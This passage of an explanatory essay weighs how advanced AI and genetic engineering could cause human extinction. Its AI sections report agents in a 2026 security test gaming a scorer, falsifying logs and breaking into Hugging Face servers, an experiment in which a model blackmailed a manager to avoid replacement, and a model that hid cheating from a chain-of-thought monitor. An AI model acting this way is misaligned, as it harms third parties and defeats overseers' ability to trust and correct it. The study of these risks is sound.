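Ordinary climate change, even if an AI accelerated it, would probably leave somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. The team thought a deliberate effort to heat the planet far more severely could leave nowhere habitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), but the team added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The study gives good reasons to think extinction would be very hard to cause, but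 it does not establish its original hypothesis.

In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died, because it would still have survivors to find.

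Vermeer's team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. They thought someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. They considered each route mostly by itself, although they recognised that a capable adversary might combine several. One disaster would not have to kill nearly everyone if another then struck the survivors.

Some critics replied that an AI much more intelligent than the researchers would not be limited to the three methods they had thought of. This is logically correct, since a study of three methods cannot show that every method would fail. But a claim about unknown methods is hard to test, and any method would still have to kill people in thousands of separate places.

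The critics' other reply, that an AI could take control first, is stronger. Taking control might require killing few people or none. In May 1940, for example, Dutch forces surrendered soon after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million. An AI that had gained lasting control could cause extinction over centuries, and people on a remote island could not wait for the danger to pass as they might during an epidemic. The AI could also make people maintain its power stations and computers until robots replaced them, which would make the fourth ability on Vermeer's list much easier to acquire.

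The critics still have to explain how an AI would gain control and keep it. The Netherlands was free again in 1945, so a quick surrender does not prove that control will be permanent. The critics also have to explain why the AI would use its control in a way that ended humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that an AI indifferent to human survival might kill everyone by altering the environment for some other purpose, so it would not need the explicit objective of causing extinction that the RAND team required.

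### Slower routes to extinction

Extinction could also happen without any person or machine killing people directly. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, the Earth might become uninhabitable, or people might lose the ability to have children.

A collapse would not be enough by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for a global disaster is not evidence for a collapse of civilisation, and that evidence for a collapse is not evidence for extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why efforts to stop the disaster would fail and why no group would survive and adapt. In terms of probability:

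P(extinction through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given that catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1% chance of causing extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.1%. Even an excellent argument that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening doesn't show how likely it would be to kill everyone.

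The second number may often be small, even if survivors were reduced to the stone-age conditions Bostrom wondered about. Nearly all of the record behind the natural baseline comes from people with stone tools, who lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors of a modern collapse might do worse, because few would know how to hunt or farm without machines, and the disaster might have damaged the land they depended on.

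Survivors would also be less able to withstand later disasters. The Sociable reports that the RAND team thought this could put even a viable group of survivors at high risk of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh says that several stresses together probably made some earlier mass extinctions worse. He considers nuclear war unlikely to cause human extinction directly and knows of no credible account in which a natural pandemic would be the main cause, but either could contribute in combination with something else. Even then, he calls total extinction "a very high bar".

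Loss of habitat is different because it could affect every refuge on Earth at once. To cause extinction, it would have to be nearly complete, since a single region with tolerable temperatures, water and food might support a few thousand people. Most current environmental damage seems well short of this. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds no plausible way for pollution, soil erosion or deforestation to cause full extinction directly, though they could make civilisation less resilient. Researchers still disagree about extreme climate change. Some have concluded that its direct risk of extinction is very low, while others say that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases properly. In one model, very high levels of carbon dioxide break up a type of low cloud and add another 8°C of warming, although there is substantial uncertainty about this result.

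If nobody could have children, the species would end within about 120 years, when the last people died of old age. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this loss of reproductive ability from extinction, because the people still alive might find a remedy. A partial loss would give them much longer. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 21 generations, or roughly 600 years, to fall to 5,000. Some chemicals that interfere with hormones may already be reducing fertility, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to call them an extinction threat. A disease that caused infertility would have to reach nearly everyone, just as a lethal one would. It might be more likely to do so if it caused no obvious illness, because isolated communities might not realise until too late that they needed to protect themselves.

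## What could advanced AI bring, and how could it cause extinction?

People are building advanced AI because they expect a great deal from it, and some of the benefits have already arrived.

### Benefits so far

Some of the clearest successes are in biology and medicine. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Working out a shape could once take a laboratory months or years. In 2020 the organisers of a blind contest tested AlphaFold on shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the protein the drug would target and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the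 highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the benefit still needs confirmation.

In mathematics, outsiders can often check a result without trusting the developer. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The contest's own graders marked DeepMind's answers. OpenAI's score was at first the company's own claim, based on marking by former medallists it had asked, but OpenAI also published the proofs. In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Anyone can check this by direct calculation.

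Other claims are harder to assess because a company can test an unreleased system on problems it chooses and announce only the successes. The results above are more than a year old, and newer systems can do more.

AI's measured effects on ordinary work are mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained most. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown probably doesn't hold for today's tools, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust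 people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

The largest hoped-for benefit of advanced AI is automated research. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, its owner can run thousands of copies. Some of them can work on building better AI, which can do research even faster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's conclusion that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade if developers kept expanding it without agreeing to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

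Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of the work in a field by a factor of *k*, while the rest, such as following patients for years, takes as long as before. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). If *s* is 80% and *k* is 100, progress is about 4.8 times as fast. Achieving a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speedup, which is impossible unless AI speeds up more than 90% of the work, however large *k* is. Simulations and automated laboratories could raise that share, but a tenfold speedup is still more plausible for software than for medicine.

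### The argument for extinction

The same abilities are the starting point of the argument that AI could cause extinction. It has six premises:

1. People build AI systems that outperform humans at most of the work on which power depends.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals over long periods.
3. Some of those goals differ from what the makers or users intended.
4. Power helps with most goals, so the systems try to gain it.
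5. People do not correct the error in time.
6. The outcome kills everyone.

The probability of the conclusion is the product of six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Someone who gives every premise 80% gets about 26%, and someone who gives every premise 50% gets below 2%, so people who disagree moderately about each premise can disagree widely about the conclusion. People can easily set the later probabilities too low by forgetting that they are conditional. For example, a system capable enough to satisfy the first premise would also be harder to correct.

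### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 is relevant to several of these premises. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days, along with one from Redwood Research. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

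OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent (a system that carries out a long series of actions by itself) had to use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. It launched tens of thousands of them, starting on 7 July.

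Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

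The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they inferred that the automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. When METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 seemed interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or earlier attempts. METR had little time to check these classifications. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. The effort was pointless either way, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

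In an early account, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Many agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, while a few refused.

Neither report gives any sign that the agents aimed to hurt people. They were trying to pass a test, they depended on computers that companies owned, and many stopped when their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. By agreement, METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The incident therefore provides almost no direct evidence about extinction, but it does provide evidence about how capable agents behave when their task and their instructions conflict. Ajeya Cotra,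 one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

### Ability and persistence

AI systems have become more capable as developers have used more computing power, more data and better training methods, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025) rated software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They found that the length of task the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could find previously unknown security flaws and combine them, which takes skill even for specialists.

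Current AI systems work much faster than people and produce much more, but their judgement is still worse on work like METR's own investigation. In six days, METR's AI agents read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People could not have done this in that time, but the agents made errors that METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided.

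Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, doubts that language models, the most common design, will ever match people. He argues that a system that learns mainly by predicting text does not understand the physical world well and cannot plan reliably, and that more text and computing power will not fix this. He may be right about the design, but he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually by another route, so his objection is mostly about when the first premise will come true. Developers have also moved beyond predicting text and now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

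The second premise requires a system to have a goal only in the sense that it keeps acting in ways that bring about a particular result and changes its methods when one fails. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, objects to saying that OpenAI's agents "wanted" anything and compares them to a virus, which does complicated things without feelings. The comparison is fair, but it does not weaken the argument, because a virus can kill people without wanting to.

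Companies train AI systems to persist because an agent that can finish a week's work is worth more than one that stops after ten minutes. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they reasoned for longer.

These goals were still short-term, since an agent that only has to pass a test has little use for anything that happens afterwards. Groups of agents may be less limited. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and that second agent went on to direct the work of hundreds. The shared project could therefore outlast any one member, but it lasted only days, and nobody has yet shown an AI system keeping an unintended goal for years.

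### Goals that nobody intended

Developers cannot specify everything they want from a system, so they reward it for scoring well on some measure. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known early example, a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game showed a simple form of misalignment by circling to hit the same targets for points and never finishing the race.

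More capable systems cheat in more complicated ways. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July attack and found that elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on. Training had then reinforced the cheating, which may explain some of what the agents did later.

Developers can often fix such behaviour once they know about it. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to break into other systems during the test by a factor of more than 100, so an internal test may not show how a product will behave.

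Developers can only penalise the cheating they detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its chain of thought mentioned cheating. The model learned to stop mentioning it, but often still cheated.

Ample evidence shows that AI systems sometimes pursue things their makers did not intend. The argument that AI could cause extinction also requires the unintended goal to be lasting and ambitious enough to conflict with human survival. A system that cheats on a test might have no such goal.

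### Why power would be useful

An AI system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as more resources, continued operation and protection from changes to their goals. Writers now call this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

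LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this fear in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that the drive to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, and that intelligence alone would not produce it in a machine. This is a good answer to the idea that any intelligent machine would want to rule, but not to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on such a drive.

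The July incident gives instrumental convergence some support. Several OpenAI agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords that might be useful to the group. In METR's sample of 100, 66 showed a general interest in shared computing infrastructure or passwords. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing, and risked crashing, so that others could learn from the experiment. These sacrifices do not look like self-preservation, but they fit the broader theory because they served the shared aim of fooling the scorer.

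*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, tested self-preservation more directly. It gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that a manager planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Anthropic had deliberately left few harmless ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not predict behaviour in real offices. In a variant of the experiment, however, the model blackmailed him in 55% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real and in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

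Another objection, an economic one, is that seeking power is worthwhile only if the gains outweigh the effort and risk, and an AI system that needed more computers would normally do better to ask for them than to steal them. This seems convincing for present systems, but it becomes less so as systems grow more capable, because taking things by force or fraud would then be easier and less risky for them.

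### Noticing the error in time

Operators deal with most faulty machines by switching them off and looking for the fault. This fails if events move too fast, if they miss the signs, or if the machine hides the fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. The most worrying form is a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems aligned during training but shows different priorities after release, once it is capable enough to act on them.

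Events did move quickly in July. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came six days later, and it took until 20 July for OpenAI to connect the activity with the attack.

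METR also found that agents had falsified the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these cases occurred in small, obvious tests, and whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. These limits weaken the evidence of deception, but agents could use the same skill against human overseers.

Training can reduce deceptive behaviour, at least in tests. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a new kind of training cut covert rule-breaking by one model, o3, from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The trained model also identified tests as tests more often, which accounted for part of the improvement. Developers therefore cannot be sure how much of the improvement will continue outside tests.

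In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the July incident. She also says that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. OpenAI's findings partly support her. The company already had software for monitoring chains of thought but wasn't running any on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

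Better practice would probably have stopped this attack. That is reassuring about the technology but less so about the people, because the premise concerns whether they will correct errors, and a company that has monitoring but leaves it off has failed to do so. Such monitoring also works only as long as a system's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

### From loss of control to extinction

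Losing control of an AI system would not by itself kill anyone. Even a system that aimed at extinction would face the obstacles the RAND study described. But a system in control might also kill people through indifference, as ÓhÉigeartaigh pointed out.

One way AI could cause extinction is by overheating the Earth. People now use energy at about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If an industry run by AI doubled energy use every five years, with sources such as nuclear fusion, then in less than 50 years the heat would reach about a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The planet would probably warm by more than 10°C, and each further doubling would add as much heat as all the earlier growth. The growth rate is invented, but the example doesn't require AI to be hostile to people.

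On the other hand, such a system might give up very little by sparing people. Eight billion humans use a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so a system with even slight concern for them might leave them a habitable planet, and one trained on human writing may well have some concern. Those who expect extinction reply that developers do not know how to guarantee even slight concern, and that the Earth is the closest source of materials. No experiment has tested either claim. The last premise therefore relies more on argument than the others do, and is probably the easiest to doubt.

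### Gradual loss of human influence

AI might cause extinction without any system going rogue. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems do most of the work, the fighting and the writing, this dependence weakens. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

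Every step could seem sensible to the people taking it. A company that kept slower human staff would lose business to one that replaced them, and a minister who ignored good advice from an AI system would make worse decisions. The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies with few employees could lobby for laws that suited them, and those laws would speed up the replacement of people elsewhere. Grey and Segerie classify such dangers as systemic, since no single AI system has to behave badly. At the extreme, people could lose access to land, energy and food because other uses paid better.

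People would still own property and have votes, and they could ask AI systems to warn them. Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that property and votes are only as strong as the institutions that uphold them, and that those institutions would need human cooperation less every year. Humanity could plausibly lose control of its future this way, which would be an existential catastrophe. Extinction is less plausible, because an economy that rich could feed everyone at trivial cost, and humanity would die out only if it failed to do so everywhere.

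### Military escalation

AI could also cause extinction through war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build the most advanced AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some governments might let AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several have given assurances that they will not, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and doing so might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

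A race could also make states misjudge one another. States can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't easily measure a rival's AI, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A government might also strike first because it feared that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such a search, even one by a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government could still act on a mistaken fear. But AI might also make war less likely by helping to monitor arms agreements or giving leaders better advice.

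A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so it would have to combine with something else to cause extinction. The danger particular to AI is that governments that fear losing might give AI systems control over weapons and factories and be unable to take it back.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the best-known alternative to this way of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can keep a capable system from acquiring too much of it. They would rather work on limiting power than on guaranteeing that an arbitrarily powerful system has the right goals. Engineers already have many suitable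 methods, such as giving each program only the access it needs, automatic cut-offs, outside audits, and designs that make actions reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They think few real tasks are like chess, where machines far outclass people because speed is decisive. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, where chance limits everyone, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, it would be much harder for an AI system to recruit the human helpers it might need.

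Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to do less harm than many people fear. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was reportedly cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed commercially. They think poor safety was part of the reason. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, so it offers little reassurance about the danger of escalation.

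The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two positions as rival worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to those who hold it.

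The Hugging Face intrusion lends some support to each side. OpenAI had neglected the kind of precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and this led to long delays in its own research, the kind of setback from which they expect companies to learn. But their approach depends on people deciding how much power a system gets, and in July the agents obtained a good deal of access that nobody had decided to give them.

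## What could genetic engineering bring, and how could it cause extinction?

Doctors already use genetic engineering to treat people who would otherwise die young, so its benefits are easier to measure than those of advanced AI. Both the benefits and the dangers come from the ability to read, edit and write DNA.

### Reading, editing and writing DNA

DNA is a long molecule that stores information in the order of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The human genome, the complete set of this information in a person, has about three billion letters. Many stretches of it, called genes, contain the instructions for making a particular protein, and proteins carry out most of the cell's functions.

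Reading DNA means finding the order of its letters. An international project took 13 years and nearly $3 billion to read the first human genome, but a laboratory can now read one for a few hundred dollars. Editing means changing the letters in a living cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, the gene changes or stops working. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter without cutting through both strands of the DNA.

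Writing DNA means making it from chemicals, and many companies will do this for a customer who sends them a sequence. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made an entire bacterial genome of about a million letters and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the control of the new genome. They still needed an existing cell, and nobody has yet built a living cell entirely from non-living parts. Biologists are also much better at writing DNA than at predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do.

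### Benefits so far

In sickle-cell disease, an inherited fault makes red blood cells stiff and curved, so they block blood vessels and cause severe pain, organ damage and early death. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them so that they make a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth, and return them. Vertex, which sells the treatment, reported in June 2025 that 43 of the 45 patients it had followed for long enough had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But patients first need harsh chemotherapy, and the American list price is $2.2 million. Most of the nearly eight million people with the disease live in countries where hardly anyone could pay that.

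A treatment can also be made for one person. In 2025 Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues described treating KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. About half of infants with the severe form of this condition die early. The team developed a base editor for his mutation in six months and gave him the first dose when he was about seven months old. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. The study had one patient and no comparison group, and his doctors could not safely take a liver sample to see how many cells had changed.

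Gene editing may eventually help with common diseases too. In a trial that Luke Laffin and colleagues published in November 2025, a single infusion switched off a gene in the liver and lowered "bad" cholesterol by about half at the highest dose. The trial had 15 participants, too few to show whether the treatment prevents heart attacks.

Vaccines have helped far more people. Since 1986 manufacturers have made hepatitis B vaccine with engineered yeast, and in 2020 two companies designed RNA vaccines against COVID-19 within days of seeing the virus's genome. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines, some of them conventional, prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), using more cautious assumptions, estimated that they prevented about 2.5 million by the end of 2024.

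Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies of genetically modified crops. On average, farmers who adopted them used 37% less pesticide, harvested 22% more and made 68% more profit, with larger gains in yield and profit in developing countries. Results varied widely, and crops that resist insects did better than crops that tolerate weedkiller.

### Why an engineered pathogen could be worse than a natural one

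Natural selection favours the pathogens that leave the most copies, and killing every host is rarely the best way to do that, because a host that dies quickly has less time to infect others. In 1950, for example, Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years somewhat milder strains had largely replaced it, and the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance.

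A person designing a pathogen could aim directly at harm. They could also, in principle, combine properties that would be very unlikely to arise together in nature, because evolution works by small steps that must each succeed on their own.

An engineered pathogen might not keep the traits its designer gave it. Once it began spreading between people, it would evolve like any other pathogen, and if its deadliness slowed its spread, milder variants would tend to replace it. Deadly pathogens don't always become milder, however. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but slowly enough to spread widely first.

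### Obstacles to killing everyone

A standard calculation in epidemiology gives an idea of how hard it would be to infect the whole world. Suppose that nobody is immune, people mix at random and nobody takes precautions. If each early case infects *R* other people on average, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e<sup>−*Rz*</sup>

| People infected by each early case | Share who never catch it | Number, out of 8.3 billion |
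|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 0.7% | 58 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 380,000 |
| 15 (similar to measles) | 0.00003% | 2,500 |

The disease would also have to kill almost everyone who caught it. The most contagious known human diseases kill a small share of the people they infect, and those that kill nearly everyone without treatment, such as rabies, spread poorly or slowly between people.

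A pathogen would also spread less easily in the real world than in the calculation, because people do not mix at random and they isolate themselves when they are frightened. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa closed its harbours and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people.

People's immune systems differ as well. About 1% of people of European descent have two copies of a gene variant that makes them highly resistant to the most common forms of HIV, although their ancestors were never exposed to the virus. Public-health measures can stop some epidemics even without a vaccine. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800 before health workers contained it by finding and isolating cases.

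A capable designer might overcome some of these obstacles, but extinction would require overcoming all of them almost perfectly. An engineered disease that killed hundreds of millions of people is therefore much easier to imagine than one that killed everyone. However, the calculation covers only a single epidemic, and a pathogen that could survive in animals or soil might later reach people who had escaped the first wave. Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked a fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian to the decline of about 500 species and the presumed extinction of 90. Other researchers disputed how well the data support those numbers, but a disease can more easily wipe out one species if it can also live in others.

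### Accidents, states and small groups

Laboratories have released dangerous pathogens by accident many times. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the outbreak did not spread further. For an accident to cause human extinction, someone must already have made a pathogen capable of killing everyone, and few people would do that knowingly.

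The Soviet plant belonged to the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared contagious diseases, including smallpox, as weapons and used genetic engineering to try to make pathogens more dangerous. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. The convention still has no system of inspections.

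The Soviet programme is alarming evidence of what a state can do in secret, but it was meant to win or deter a war. A government that wants to survive has a strong reason not to release a disease it cannot keep away from its own people. It might still build one as a last-resort deterrent, or lose control of one.

Small groups are more likely to include someone who wants mass death for its own sake, but they have fewer resources. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had trained scientists and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader predicted Armageddon, but even Aum expected its own followers to survive. The group tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents in the early 1990s and apparently hurt nobody. It then turned to nerve gas, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Richard Danzig and colleagues (2011), who interviewed former members,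 concluded that the group had lacked practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. AI systems may now be making such skills easier to acquire.

In these cases, the people with the greatest resources did not want extinction, and those who came closest to wanting it could not cause it. This is somewhat reassuring, but there are only a few cases, all from a time when biotechnology was much more difficult and expensive.

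### Mirror life

Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. It worries some biologists more than any engineered virus does, because it might avoid several of the usual obstacles to causing human extinction at once and because well-meaning scientists might create it.

Many molecules come in two mirror-image versions, a property that chemists call chirality, or handedness. Life almost always uses only one version of each. Its proteins contain left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. The molecules of life bind to one another largely by shape, so a mirror-image molecule may not fit, just as a left-hand glove doesn't fit a right hand. In a comment for *Nature*, Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, gives the example of mirror-image glucose, which tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but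 provides no calories because our enzymes can't process it.

The same mismatch makes mirror-image molecules useful as medicines. The body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them mildly, and researchers are developing dozens as possible drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says these molecules are not the focus of concern. They cannot reproduce, whereas a mirror bacterium could. Evolution could not produce such a bacterium from existing life, because all of a cell's molecules would have to be reversed at the same time.

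The idea that mirror life might be dangerous goes back at least to 1992, but nobody had examined it thoroughly until 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write that most of them had begun as sceptics, and the group included people whose long-term goal had been to create mirror bacteria. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

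They first argue that the immune system might struggle to recognise mirror bacteria, because it relies heavily on molecules that fit an invader's molecules. For example, cells cut foreign proteins into pieces and display them to other immune cells, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body usually clears them. If the body responded only weakly to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They might not need to be adapted to any particular species, so the same bacterium could infect people, other animals and plants.

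Mirror bacteria might also have few enemies outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many predators might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics made by other microbes might not affect them. They could not use much of the food around them, but some nutrients common in nature have no handedness, and they could use those. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species and evolve as they did so. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

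This still falls short of extinction. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a claim that mirror cells could "end all life on Earth", which goes well beyond the analysis in *Science*. But mirror bacteria would weaken the best argument that some people would survive, which is that islanders can close their harbours until an epidemic ends. A bacterium that lived in soil and water might keep infecting people indefinitely. It could also destroy the crops and livestock that survivors depended on.

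Medicine would help some people. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), notes from a meeting of experts in Britain, says that some current antibiotics would work. WHO thinks it should be possible to develop vaccines, although making and distributing them quickly would be very difficult. Neither antibiotics nor vaccines could protect whole ecosystems. Scientists could try to build mirror bacteria that cannot grow outside a laboratory, but Adamala and colleagues write that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard and that someone else could deliberately remove it.

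### Objections to the warning

Many critics think mirror life is too far away to worry about. Zhu reports that his group took nearly four years to make a single fragment of a mirror protein, and a bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components. Even if chemists could make them all, they would still have to assemble them into a working cell, which nobody can do with ordinary components. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, calls the step from mirror molecules to a living organism "an enormous leap" (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

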